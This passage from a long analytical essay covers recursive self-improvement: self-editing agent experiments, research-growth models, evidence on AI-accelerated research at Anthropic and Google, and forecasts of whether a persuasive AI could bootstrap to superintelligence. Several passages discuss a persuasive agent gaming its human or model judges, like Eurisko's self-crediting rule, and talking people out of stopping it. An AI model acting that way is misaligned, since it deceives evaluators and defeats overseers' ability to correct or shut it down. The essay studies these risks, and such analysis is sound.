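Robeyns and colleagues also ran their self-modification loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where it brought little improvement. One of the agent's models, o3-mini, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76% across the two before any self-modification. The researchers suspect that parts of the scaffold meant to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

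The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of working versions of an agent and picks a parent from it at random, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. A mediocre version can therefore still become the ancestor of a good one. A language model, given a fixed prompt, studies the parent's attempt at a task and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, and the copy joins the archive after testing. As with the simpler loop, only the scaffold changes.

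Zhang and colleagues report that 80 rounds of self-modification raised an agent's score on a subset of Polyglot, a programming test in several languages, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full test, mostly tasks the agent had not practiced on, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original paper also reported a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench problems. These agents pass the inheritance check because improved versions do the later editing, but all the gains are in programming.

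### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent cannot edit the prompt used to propose its improvements, which people wrote for coding. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that performs tasks and an improver that edits the program, including the improver itself. The improver's only initial instruction was to modify any part of the code. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

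The new freedom brought no advantage in programming. Hyperagents improved from 14.0% to 34.0% on the practice tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot test, gains similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Zhang and colleagues then ran hyperagents on two other domains at once. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. In the other, it wrote the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During development the robot had to learn to walk, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. The table gives median test scores over five runs of each method, on a scale from 0 to 1.

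| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these domains | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with the improver frozen | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The zeros for paper review make the gains look larger than they were. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, whereas random guessing would have been right half the time. An existing human-designed reviewer scored 0.63. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance in both domains, but they reached their scores without anyone adapting them.

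The most important experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new domain. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and had them grade solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A task agent gave each solution one of four grades, and its score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts. The researchers kept the improver frozen and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They also transferred the task agent and the improver separately, pairing each with the original version of the other, to see which part mattered.

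| Transferred from papers and robots | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver's skill at improving agents. Being good at reviewing papers and training robots helped little with producing a good grader. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had done well at both tasks, but they gained nothing in the typical run.

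The improvers had learned to track scores across versions and to keep notes. They noted that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer, at 63%, but rejected too many papers. They later noted that version 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%. These habits are useful in any domain where performance is scored.

However, the graders also started at zero because of badly formatted answers. Picking one of the four grades at random would be right about a quarter of the time, so a good part of the 0.63 may come from formatting answers correctly. The transferred improvers had already solved that problem once, for paper review. The gain was much smaller when the researchers started from a working grader that people had designed. After 200 rounds with a transferred improver, its accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

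Zhang and colleagues also tested whether earlier self-improvement makes later self-improvement more successful. They let the improver edit itself for 200 rounds on grading. Hyperagents with experience on tasks involving papers and robots reached 0.64, and those starting fresh reached 0.61, a difference that chance could easily explain. If improvement compounded strongly, the experienced group should have scored clearly higher. But the hand-designed grader scored only 0.67 on the same test, so both groups may have been near this model's limit. In general, progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never changed.

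In another experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the method of choosing parents. The average score was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the hyperagents' changes, and 0.53 with the method that people had designed, but none of these differences is statistically reliable. A 100-round run on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes), roughly 60% of them for testing.

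### Learning more from past attempts

An agent that edits itself after studying one failure can mistake an accident for a general weakness. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two records to compare, either the same agent's attempts at two different tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent solved a task that another did not, the second could look for what the first had done differently.

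With 24 self-modifications, success on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of modifications and tests. On 60 SWE-bench problems, success rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the older method solved only three fewer problems. The two runs took roughly 320 and 770 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips.

The improved scaffolds also helped in other settings. The one developed on Polyglot raised the score on a harder software test from 16.7% to 26.7%. Another, developed with one company's model, raised the score of a different company's model from 45% to 75% on the 60 SWE-bench problems. Since the improvement carried over to another model, it must lie in how the agent organizes its work. Such gains can be large when the starting scaffold wastes much of a model's ability, but should shrink once it no longer does. All these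 tests were in programming, and the paper makes no claim about other kinds of agent.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) had agents edit themselves without task scores. The agents instead read records of earlier self-editing, including edits that had gone wrong. Two lines of agents, each with its own general instructions, ran for ten generations and shared their records. The researchers did this once with OpenAI models, for $6.52, and once with DeepSeek models, for $4.03. In both runs, the average score of the two final agents beat the starting agent's score on all three programming tests. The largest single gain was from 43.8% to 55.1% on a test of command-line work.

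A second version of the experiment removed the recursion by having the original agent do all the editing, so improvements accumulated in what it edited while the editor itself stayed the same. The table compares average success on 120 SWE-bench problems.

| | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| After ten generations, original agent edits | 74.6% | 83.8% |
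| After ten generations, latest agent edits | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Letting the improved agent do the editing gave better results in both cases, as recursive self-improvement requires. But the difference was about two problems out of 120 with the OpenAI models and three or four with the DeepSeek models. Researchers would need many more runs to be confident that the effect is real, and more generations to find out whether it grows.

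Agents that do AI research are a more direct test than coding agents. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese technology site, describes a research agent called AIDE² that ran by itself for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its own search strategy, memory and handling of context. Each accepted version carried out the next round. On four tests not used to select the improvements, including one on weather prediction, the final agent matched or beat a human-engineered research agent. This is probably the best result so far showing both that an agent can build on its own improvements and that those improvements can help in other domains. Seven improvements are too few to show whether each made the next one easier to find.

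### Editing the weights

A language model's knowledge is mostly in its weights, so an agent that changes only its scaffold leaves most of that knowledge unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models change their weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights, mathematics problems to practice on, and a way to compare answers with and without an edit. The models could also inspect their own internal activity. The software blocked ordinary training, so the models had to work out every change by reasoning and testing.

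The largest model, with 27 billion weights, often kept writing until it ran out of space, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. According to its own output in one session, 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, while 96% of those it finished were correct. Its most successful edit, from another session, raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. The edit may have helped the model finish its reasoning more than it improved the reasoning itself.

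This was one of eight sessions, and in five of them the model withdrew its edit. Accuracy only rose from session to session, because each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one. But every session started from the original weights, so no improved model ever did the next round of editing. The result therefore fails the inheritance check, although it shows that a model can improve its own weights without training. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

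The smaller models had access to their weights but did not improve themselves. The smallest made no edit. The two middle-sized models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and one went from getting 47.5% of problems right to getting none right.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a small block of weights in a copy of the largest model, which left it unable to solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty part and repaired the copy enough to score 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. It had tested the repair only on written mathematics, yet the copy's score on six image tests also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%. The repair helped in both domains because the damage had harmed everything the copy did, whereas a healthy model seldom has one fault that holds back all its abilities.

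### What checking costs

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted the tokens that agents use to improve themselves. It compared several methods, none of which changed the model's weights, as agents worked through 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks with each of two models. The three most elaborate methods used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks themselves, and 74.8% to 93.6% of those self-improvement tokens went to checking whether changes helped. In one case, a method used 497 million tokens just to retest versions it had already kept, while the tasks took 182 million.

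A much simpler method matched or beat the three elaborate methods in every setting while using about a third as many tokens. After every four tasks, the agent looked at recent failures and, without testing the changes, revised a short note to itself that it read before each new task. Its average success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent that never changed, and it used 3.6% more tokens. Many of the differences in accuracy come to only one or two tasks, so the token saving over the elaborate methods is better established than any advantage in accuracy.

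The simple method avoids most of the resource-intensive checks because a bad note does little harm and the agent can revise it four tasks later. An agent that rewrites its own editing tools or weights can break itself, as the middle-sized Qwen models did, so it needs those checks more.

### A persuasion agent in the same loop

A coding agent can use the skill it practices to edit itself, but a persuasion agent would need a separate improver that can program, as the hyperagents had for paper review. Such a system might well become more persuasive, but its improvement would come from skill at programming and diagnosing failures.

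Researchers could test this by repeating the grading experiment with a hyperagent developed on persuasion, transferring its task agent and its improver separately to programming or chemistry. If persuasive skill itself leads to other skills, the task agent should help when transferred alone. If only the improver helps, then persuasion served only as practice for the improver.

Testing a persuasion agent is also expensive. If changes in individual listeners' opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,300 listeners per version to reliably detect a one-point difference between two versions of the agent. At 14 minutes a conversation, that is nearly 1,500 hours per version, or about 150,000 hours for a run with 100 versions. Paying the listeners $20 an hour would cost about $3 million, which a large company could afford.

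Persuasive skill could distort tests of whether such an agent had improved in other domains. If people or language models grade the agent's chemistry or research plans, a more persuasive version could earn higher marks for work that is no better. Software tests avoid this problem because a program passes or fails them regardless of how well its author argues. Eurisko's self-crediting rule exploited a weakness in how the program rated its rules, and a persuasive agent could exploit its judges in a similar way just by being persuasive.

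## Estimating whether the gains compound

Self-editing agents have run for at most a few hundred rounds on fixed tasks. They provide little evidence about whether gains would compound across a whole AI company, where thousands of researchers and a growing stock of chips contribute to the next AI model. To estimate that, forecasters have borrowed an economic model of how research drives growth.

### When research feeds on itself

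Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much performance developers get from a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do what used to take twice as many. Let *L* be research input, the amount of useful research work per year. In the model, the percentage growth of *A* per year is proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles progress, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve by another 1%. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research.

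While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does it, *L* rises with *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers. Suppose *L* doubles whenever *A* does. Growth is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it speeds up as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* exceeds 1.

If β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before. If λ is 1.2 instead, each takes about 0.87 times as long. The table shows how many years each doubling takes if the first takes one year.

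| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 1.23 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 5th | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 10th | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| All ten | 30.3 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Even when *r* is 0.7, the process reaches ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, but it takes three decades. Chalmers's argument counts generations of systems, and each generation can bring the same improvement as the one before while taking longer to arrive.

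### A persuader with a larger budget

Suppose the persuader talks investors into a tenfold increase in research input, and people do the research. In the model, software eventually reaches 10^*r* times the level it would otherwise have had, or about 5 times at *r* = 0.7 and 16 times at *r* = 1.2. With β = 1, by the time software would have doubled without the extra money, it is already at about 3 times that doubled level for *r* = 0.7 and 8 times for *r* = 1.2. After that, the lead levels off and growth returns to its old rate.

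These are large gains, and the persuader could ask for more money. Going from $1 billion a year to $1 trillion takes three tenfold increases, which would improve software about 130-fold at *r* = 0.7 and 4,000-fold at *r* = 1.2. A fourth would bring spending to $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output.

However, none of this starts a loop, because the better software does not raise *L* any further. A loop requires the rebuilt system to be a better researcher or to bring in much more money each time it improves. In the model, growth speeds up only if every tenfold improvement in software multiplies research input by more than 10^(1/*r*), which is 6.8 at *r* = 1.2 and 27 at *r* = 0.7.

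The persuasion experiments make that hard to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times the computing power added only 1.59 points of opinion change on a 100-point scale. If tenfold better software adds about as much, a gain of that size would have to be enough to make investors multiply their spending by seven. They might do so because the new system is better at other things, but then the growth would depend on those other skills rather than on persuasion.

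### Estimates of the returns to research

When software and research input both grow at steady rates, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the number of times software doubled by the number of times input doubled. A "software intelligence explosion" is one that comes from better software without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on values above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below 1.

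*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With β = 1, the lowest value would make each doubling take one and a half times as long as the last, and the highest would make it take a sixth as long. The paper builds on *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), in which Eth and Davidson consider such an explosion plausible. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their findings aren't independent.

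The main problem is that nobody has good records of either quantity. If software improved tenfold while the number of researchers rose eightfold, *r* would be about 1.1. But if the true input rose 16-fold, because each researcher also had better tools and more chips, *r* would be only 0.83. A twofold error in the input is enough to change the answer from acceleration to slowdown, and outsiders could easily be that far off about a secretive company.

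### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI research needs computing power for experiments, and while a company can copy AI systems that do research, it can't copy chips. How much the chip supply matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough research labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, the chip supply limits research output no matter how much labor is added.

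The table shows the factor by which research input grows when research labor increases and the number of chips stays the same. It assumes that labor and chips start out equally important.

| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

Even under the middle column's assumptions, an explosion looks unlikely. Research input rises only with the square root of labor, so an *r* of 1.2 for both inputs together becomes 0.6 when labor alone grows.

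*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two necessary conditions for such an explosion: σ must be above 1, and AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Its baseline estimate of σ, from data on leading AI companies, is above 1. A second estimate, which allows for the growing size of the largest models, is below 1, so whether the first condition holds depends on whether progress requires experiments near that size.

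Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If an improvement halves the computing power an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The supply of experiments therefore grows with *A*, and the bottleneck eases as progress continues. This reply is good for experiments on small models but weaker for ideas that researchers can test only on the largest model their chips can train, because such a test takes all the chips however good the software is.

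A laboratory could settle much of this by giving one team a tenth of the usual computing power for several months and comparing its discoveries with those of a similar team that has the usual amount. Until someone publishes such a test, credible answers will still vary widely.

The persuader can use the money it raises to buy chips as well as hire staff, so its one-time gain is more secure than that of an AI researcher working with a fixed number of chips. But that gain doesn't give the next version better ideas.

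### Doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts that AI may improve quickly for a while, but doubts the improvement would keep accelerating for long enough to produce a singularity. He points out that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

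The growth model already includes this as β, and the example may support the other side. Over the same four decades, density doubled about 21 times while research input doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of around 5. If better chips had done the chip research themselves, progress would have accelerated sharply. Chips have never done this, though, and AI software may have a much lower *r*.

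Thorstad also argues that even explosive growth in the inputs to AI might bring unremarkable gains in what it can do, because exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The chess and Go evidence is weaker if skill is measured by the odds of winning, since a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in those odds. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where the gains are measured directly in extra days of accurate forecasts. Persuasion also fits Thorstad's pattern, improving by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in computing power.

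He also objects that a part of the process that doesn't improve, as experiments might not, can hold back the rest, and that energy and the size of atoms limit hardware. Physical limits matter less to the software argument, because they mean growth must eventually stop but don't determine how much can happen first. He also thinks that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. This objection was strong when he made it, because there was hardly any evidence then that AI was speeding up AI research.

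Sebastian Benthall, a researcher in information science, raised a different problem in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). To achieve its goals, an agent has to predict what its actions will do. Benthall models such an agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with beliefs about the world and updates them as data comes in. By modifying itself, the agent can do the calculations faster and more accurately. But once it has drawn everything it can from its data, it needs new data to improve its predictions, and it can't get that by self-modification alone.

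If a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, even a perfect statistician needs about 265 flips to tell which, with a 5% chance of error either way. A mind that thinks a million times faster would need just as many flips and would still have to wait for them.

One reply is that today's systems learn far less from their data than they could. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so better algorithms may bring large gains before Benthall's limit applies. A second reply is that some domains let a system produce its own evidence. A Go program given the rules can play itself, and a system that writes code can run it. Both can generate enormous numbers of results without new data from the outside world.

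Neither reply removes the limit for a persuader. It may learn more from each conversation than current systems do, but it still has to wait for people to react. Benthall would also accept that an agent can go out and collect data. He concluded that policy should focus on who has access to data. This applies well to a persuader, because people will tell it things.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), provides some measured evidence from inside a leading company.

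METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

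The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9 more.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. They also found no shortage of chips or data holding progress back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

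Readers can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The redacted material may well strengthen the case, as METR implies, but the public can't verify that.

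In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The pace of progress can double without the gains compounding. In the model with *r* = 1.2 and β = 1, software has to become 32 times better before the pace doubles. That takes nearly four years if the first doubling of *A* takes a year, whereas Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within one year, probably because AI took over a larger share of the research. Once AI does all the research, this source of speedup is gone, and what happens to the pace after that depends on *r*. A higher *r* or a faster starting pace would shorten the four years, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

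Several months of fast progress could also reflect a one-time increase to a new, steady rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability and found acceleration in three. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, but at a steady rate. But several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well.

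The same three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure gave models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a similar explanation for Anthropic, in which progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and the growth rate otherwise stayed the same. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation, but he argues that the scores of its internal models rule it out. The internal scores make a single jump less likely, but they come from one company over a short period, and steady growth at a higher rate is still possible.

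### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

1. Overall capability depends on software multiplied by training computing power, so their growth rates add up. Only the software part has accelerated. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
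2. Software progress needs both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labor. Labor must therefore rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months even more labor is necessary to keep up the new pace. That brings the estimate to about 10 times.

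Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one.

The second step has the largest effect on the answer. If labor accounts for two-thirds of research input and experiments for one-third, the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3 to 5. If those shares are reversed, the range becomes 8 to 27. If we keep Cotra's equal weights but start from METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, instead of 2, labor would have to rise only about threefold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

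Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. Such self-reports are weak evidence because people can easily notice the hours a tool saves and overlook the time they spend checking its work. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

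In this calculation, it takes a tenfold speed-up in labor just to double progress, so a speed-up of that size is weaker support for an explosion than it sounds. By the same arithmetic, progress at four times the original pace would need 30 to 49 times the original labor, even if ideas did not get harder to find. AI might supply that much labor, because it can run in many copies and each improvement makes the copies better. Still, the larger the speed-up needed to explain the present pace, the more the chips must be holding research back.

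A direct test of AI's research ability gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe early results in which leading models tried to invent a new training method as good as one that people had recently published, without having seen the published method. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. This is one test based on one human invention, and AI could still speed up research a lot by doing most of the routine work while people come up with the important ideas.

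### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company's own laboratory, where AI was automating some components of the work but people remained involved.

A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its progress. The News International reports that he also credited self-improvement with Google's faster launch schedule. More frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more releases.

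Both statements may be correct. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find, so research input has to keep rising to maintain a steady pace. AI could be a major factor by supplying most of that increase without changing the pace. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking of AI that helps scientists build its successors, which need not make each round of progress faster than the last.

Google's report makes it harder to generalize from Anthropic's figure. Both companies use their own leading models in their research. If that were enough to double the pace of research, Google should have seen a similar speedup. Google may have automated less of its research or measured progress differently, or Anthropic's figure may be too high.

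### Research systems and narrow systems

The models that do this work have broad skills. They write code, run experiments and read papers, and people use all those skills to produce the next model. Even if *r* were 2 at every laboratory, a persuader that can't do research would gain almost nothing, because improving it would barely change research input.

METR's evidence concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Changing an engineer's mind for several years isn't such a task, so the evidence doesn't cover the persuader's own skill either. Progress at persuasion could be much slower than progress on the index.

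The evidence is more useful for judging a system whose one skill is programming, since programming is part of the loop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write code, fix infrastructure and carry out experiments while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Amdahl's law applies here too. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, a system that did all of it instantly would double the researcher's output, and further programming skill would add nothing. Better software would then no longer increase research input, and growth would again depend on people and chips. To get past that point, the system would have to build one that can do the other half of the job, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

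## Putting a probability on the claim

A forecaster who wants a single number for the claim can multiply the chances of its five conditions, as long as each chance assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

*P* = P(strength) × P(access | strength) × P(transfer | strength and access) × P(compounding | the first three) × P(no defeaters | the first four)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone builds a system with one extreme skill and otherwise unremarkable abilities. The forecast is the probability that it becomes a superintelligence by 2040 through self-modification that depends on that skill. The numbers in this table are guesses to show how the calculation works.

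| Condition, given those above it | Go | Persuasion | Programming and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Access to the design | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Transfer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Compounding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No defeaters | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All five | 0.002% | 0.1% | 10% |

Some of these guesses may look generous because they assume that earlier steps have already succeeded. The 0.4 for transfer applies only to a persuader whose growing skill has already led to better redesigns, and such a system has probably learned a good deal about AI along the way. For transfer by itself, 0.1 might be a fair guess, since transfer experiments give little reason to expect persuasion training to spread to chemistry. The persuader also gets the best chance of avoiding defeaters, because it can talk people out of stopping it.

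Doubling any number in a column doubles the answer, so the condition with the lowest probability could raise the answer the most. The next table shows the result when one condition becomes certain and the others stay the same.

| Condition made certain | Go | Persuasion | Programming and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002% | 0.10% | 9.7% |
| Strength | 0.002% | 0.32% | 10.8% |
| Access to the design | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
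| Transfer | 0.006% | 0.24% | 19.4% |
| Compounding | 0.02% | 0.48% | 24.3% |
| No defeaters | 0.003% | 0.12% | 16.2% |

For Go and persuasion, the total depends most on the chance of access to the design. Raising the persuader's chance of access from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5 raises the total from 0.01% to 0.4%. Proof that AI persuasion has no ceiling would raise the total only from 0.1% to 0.3%. For programming and AI research, there is little doubt about access, and the total depends most on the estimate for compounding. Raising that estimate from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the total from 2.4% to 19%.

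### Too many cautious guesses

An answer as small as the persuader's should make a forecaster suspicious of the method. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two was 25% by Silver's estimates but 74% on prediction markets, and he went on to win the nomination.

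Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who multiply stages usually make three mistakes. They forget to update on the earlier stages having succeeded, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and they avoid giving any stage a probability near 1. The last mistake alone can make anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 70% each multiply to less than 3%, compared with about 35% if each stage is at 90%.

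The first mistake, multiplying the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent, is harder to notice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is the kind of work machines can master. If it is, access, transfer and compounding each have a 90% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each condition has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the conditions tend to hold or fail together, so the correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. A forecaster who saw the first condition hold should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%.

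This could matter a lot for a system that starts from programming and AI research, but it helps one that starts from persuasion much less. If all the conditions held for a persuasive system, the most likely reason would be that it was already general before it modified itself. That possibility makes superintelligence more likely, but it doesn't make it more likely that a narrow skill could grow into superintelligence.

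Yudkowsky's harshest example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other paths because one seemed far more likely than the rest, and that he would like to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. I think most readers would agree that Kaufman is right about the method, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. But conditioning properly on even five surprising events is hard, and conditioning on thirty is much harder.

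### One vivid story

A good story produces the opposite error, making the claim seem more likely than it is. In the story about the persuader, engineers rebuild the system and "the new version does more things well". That step requires both access and transfer, and the next rebuild requires compounding. Each added detail, such as a worried manager or an investor who changes her mind, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

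Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe *AI 2027*, the best-known story of rapid AI progress, as depicting one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. A year can be more likely than any other and still have only, say, a 15% chance.

Stories can still be good forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years it covered. *AI 2027* also made numerical predictions that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. That is a respectable record for a scenario many readers thought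 wild, but it only tests predictions about the speed of general AI systems, not narrow ones.

### Separate routes

Simple arithmetic can correct Yudkowsky's second mistake, overlooking other routes. A persuader might improve its design by using its engineers' existing knowledge, pooling what rival experts know, or buying computing power. If each route independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, which is roughly the 5% in the table.

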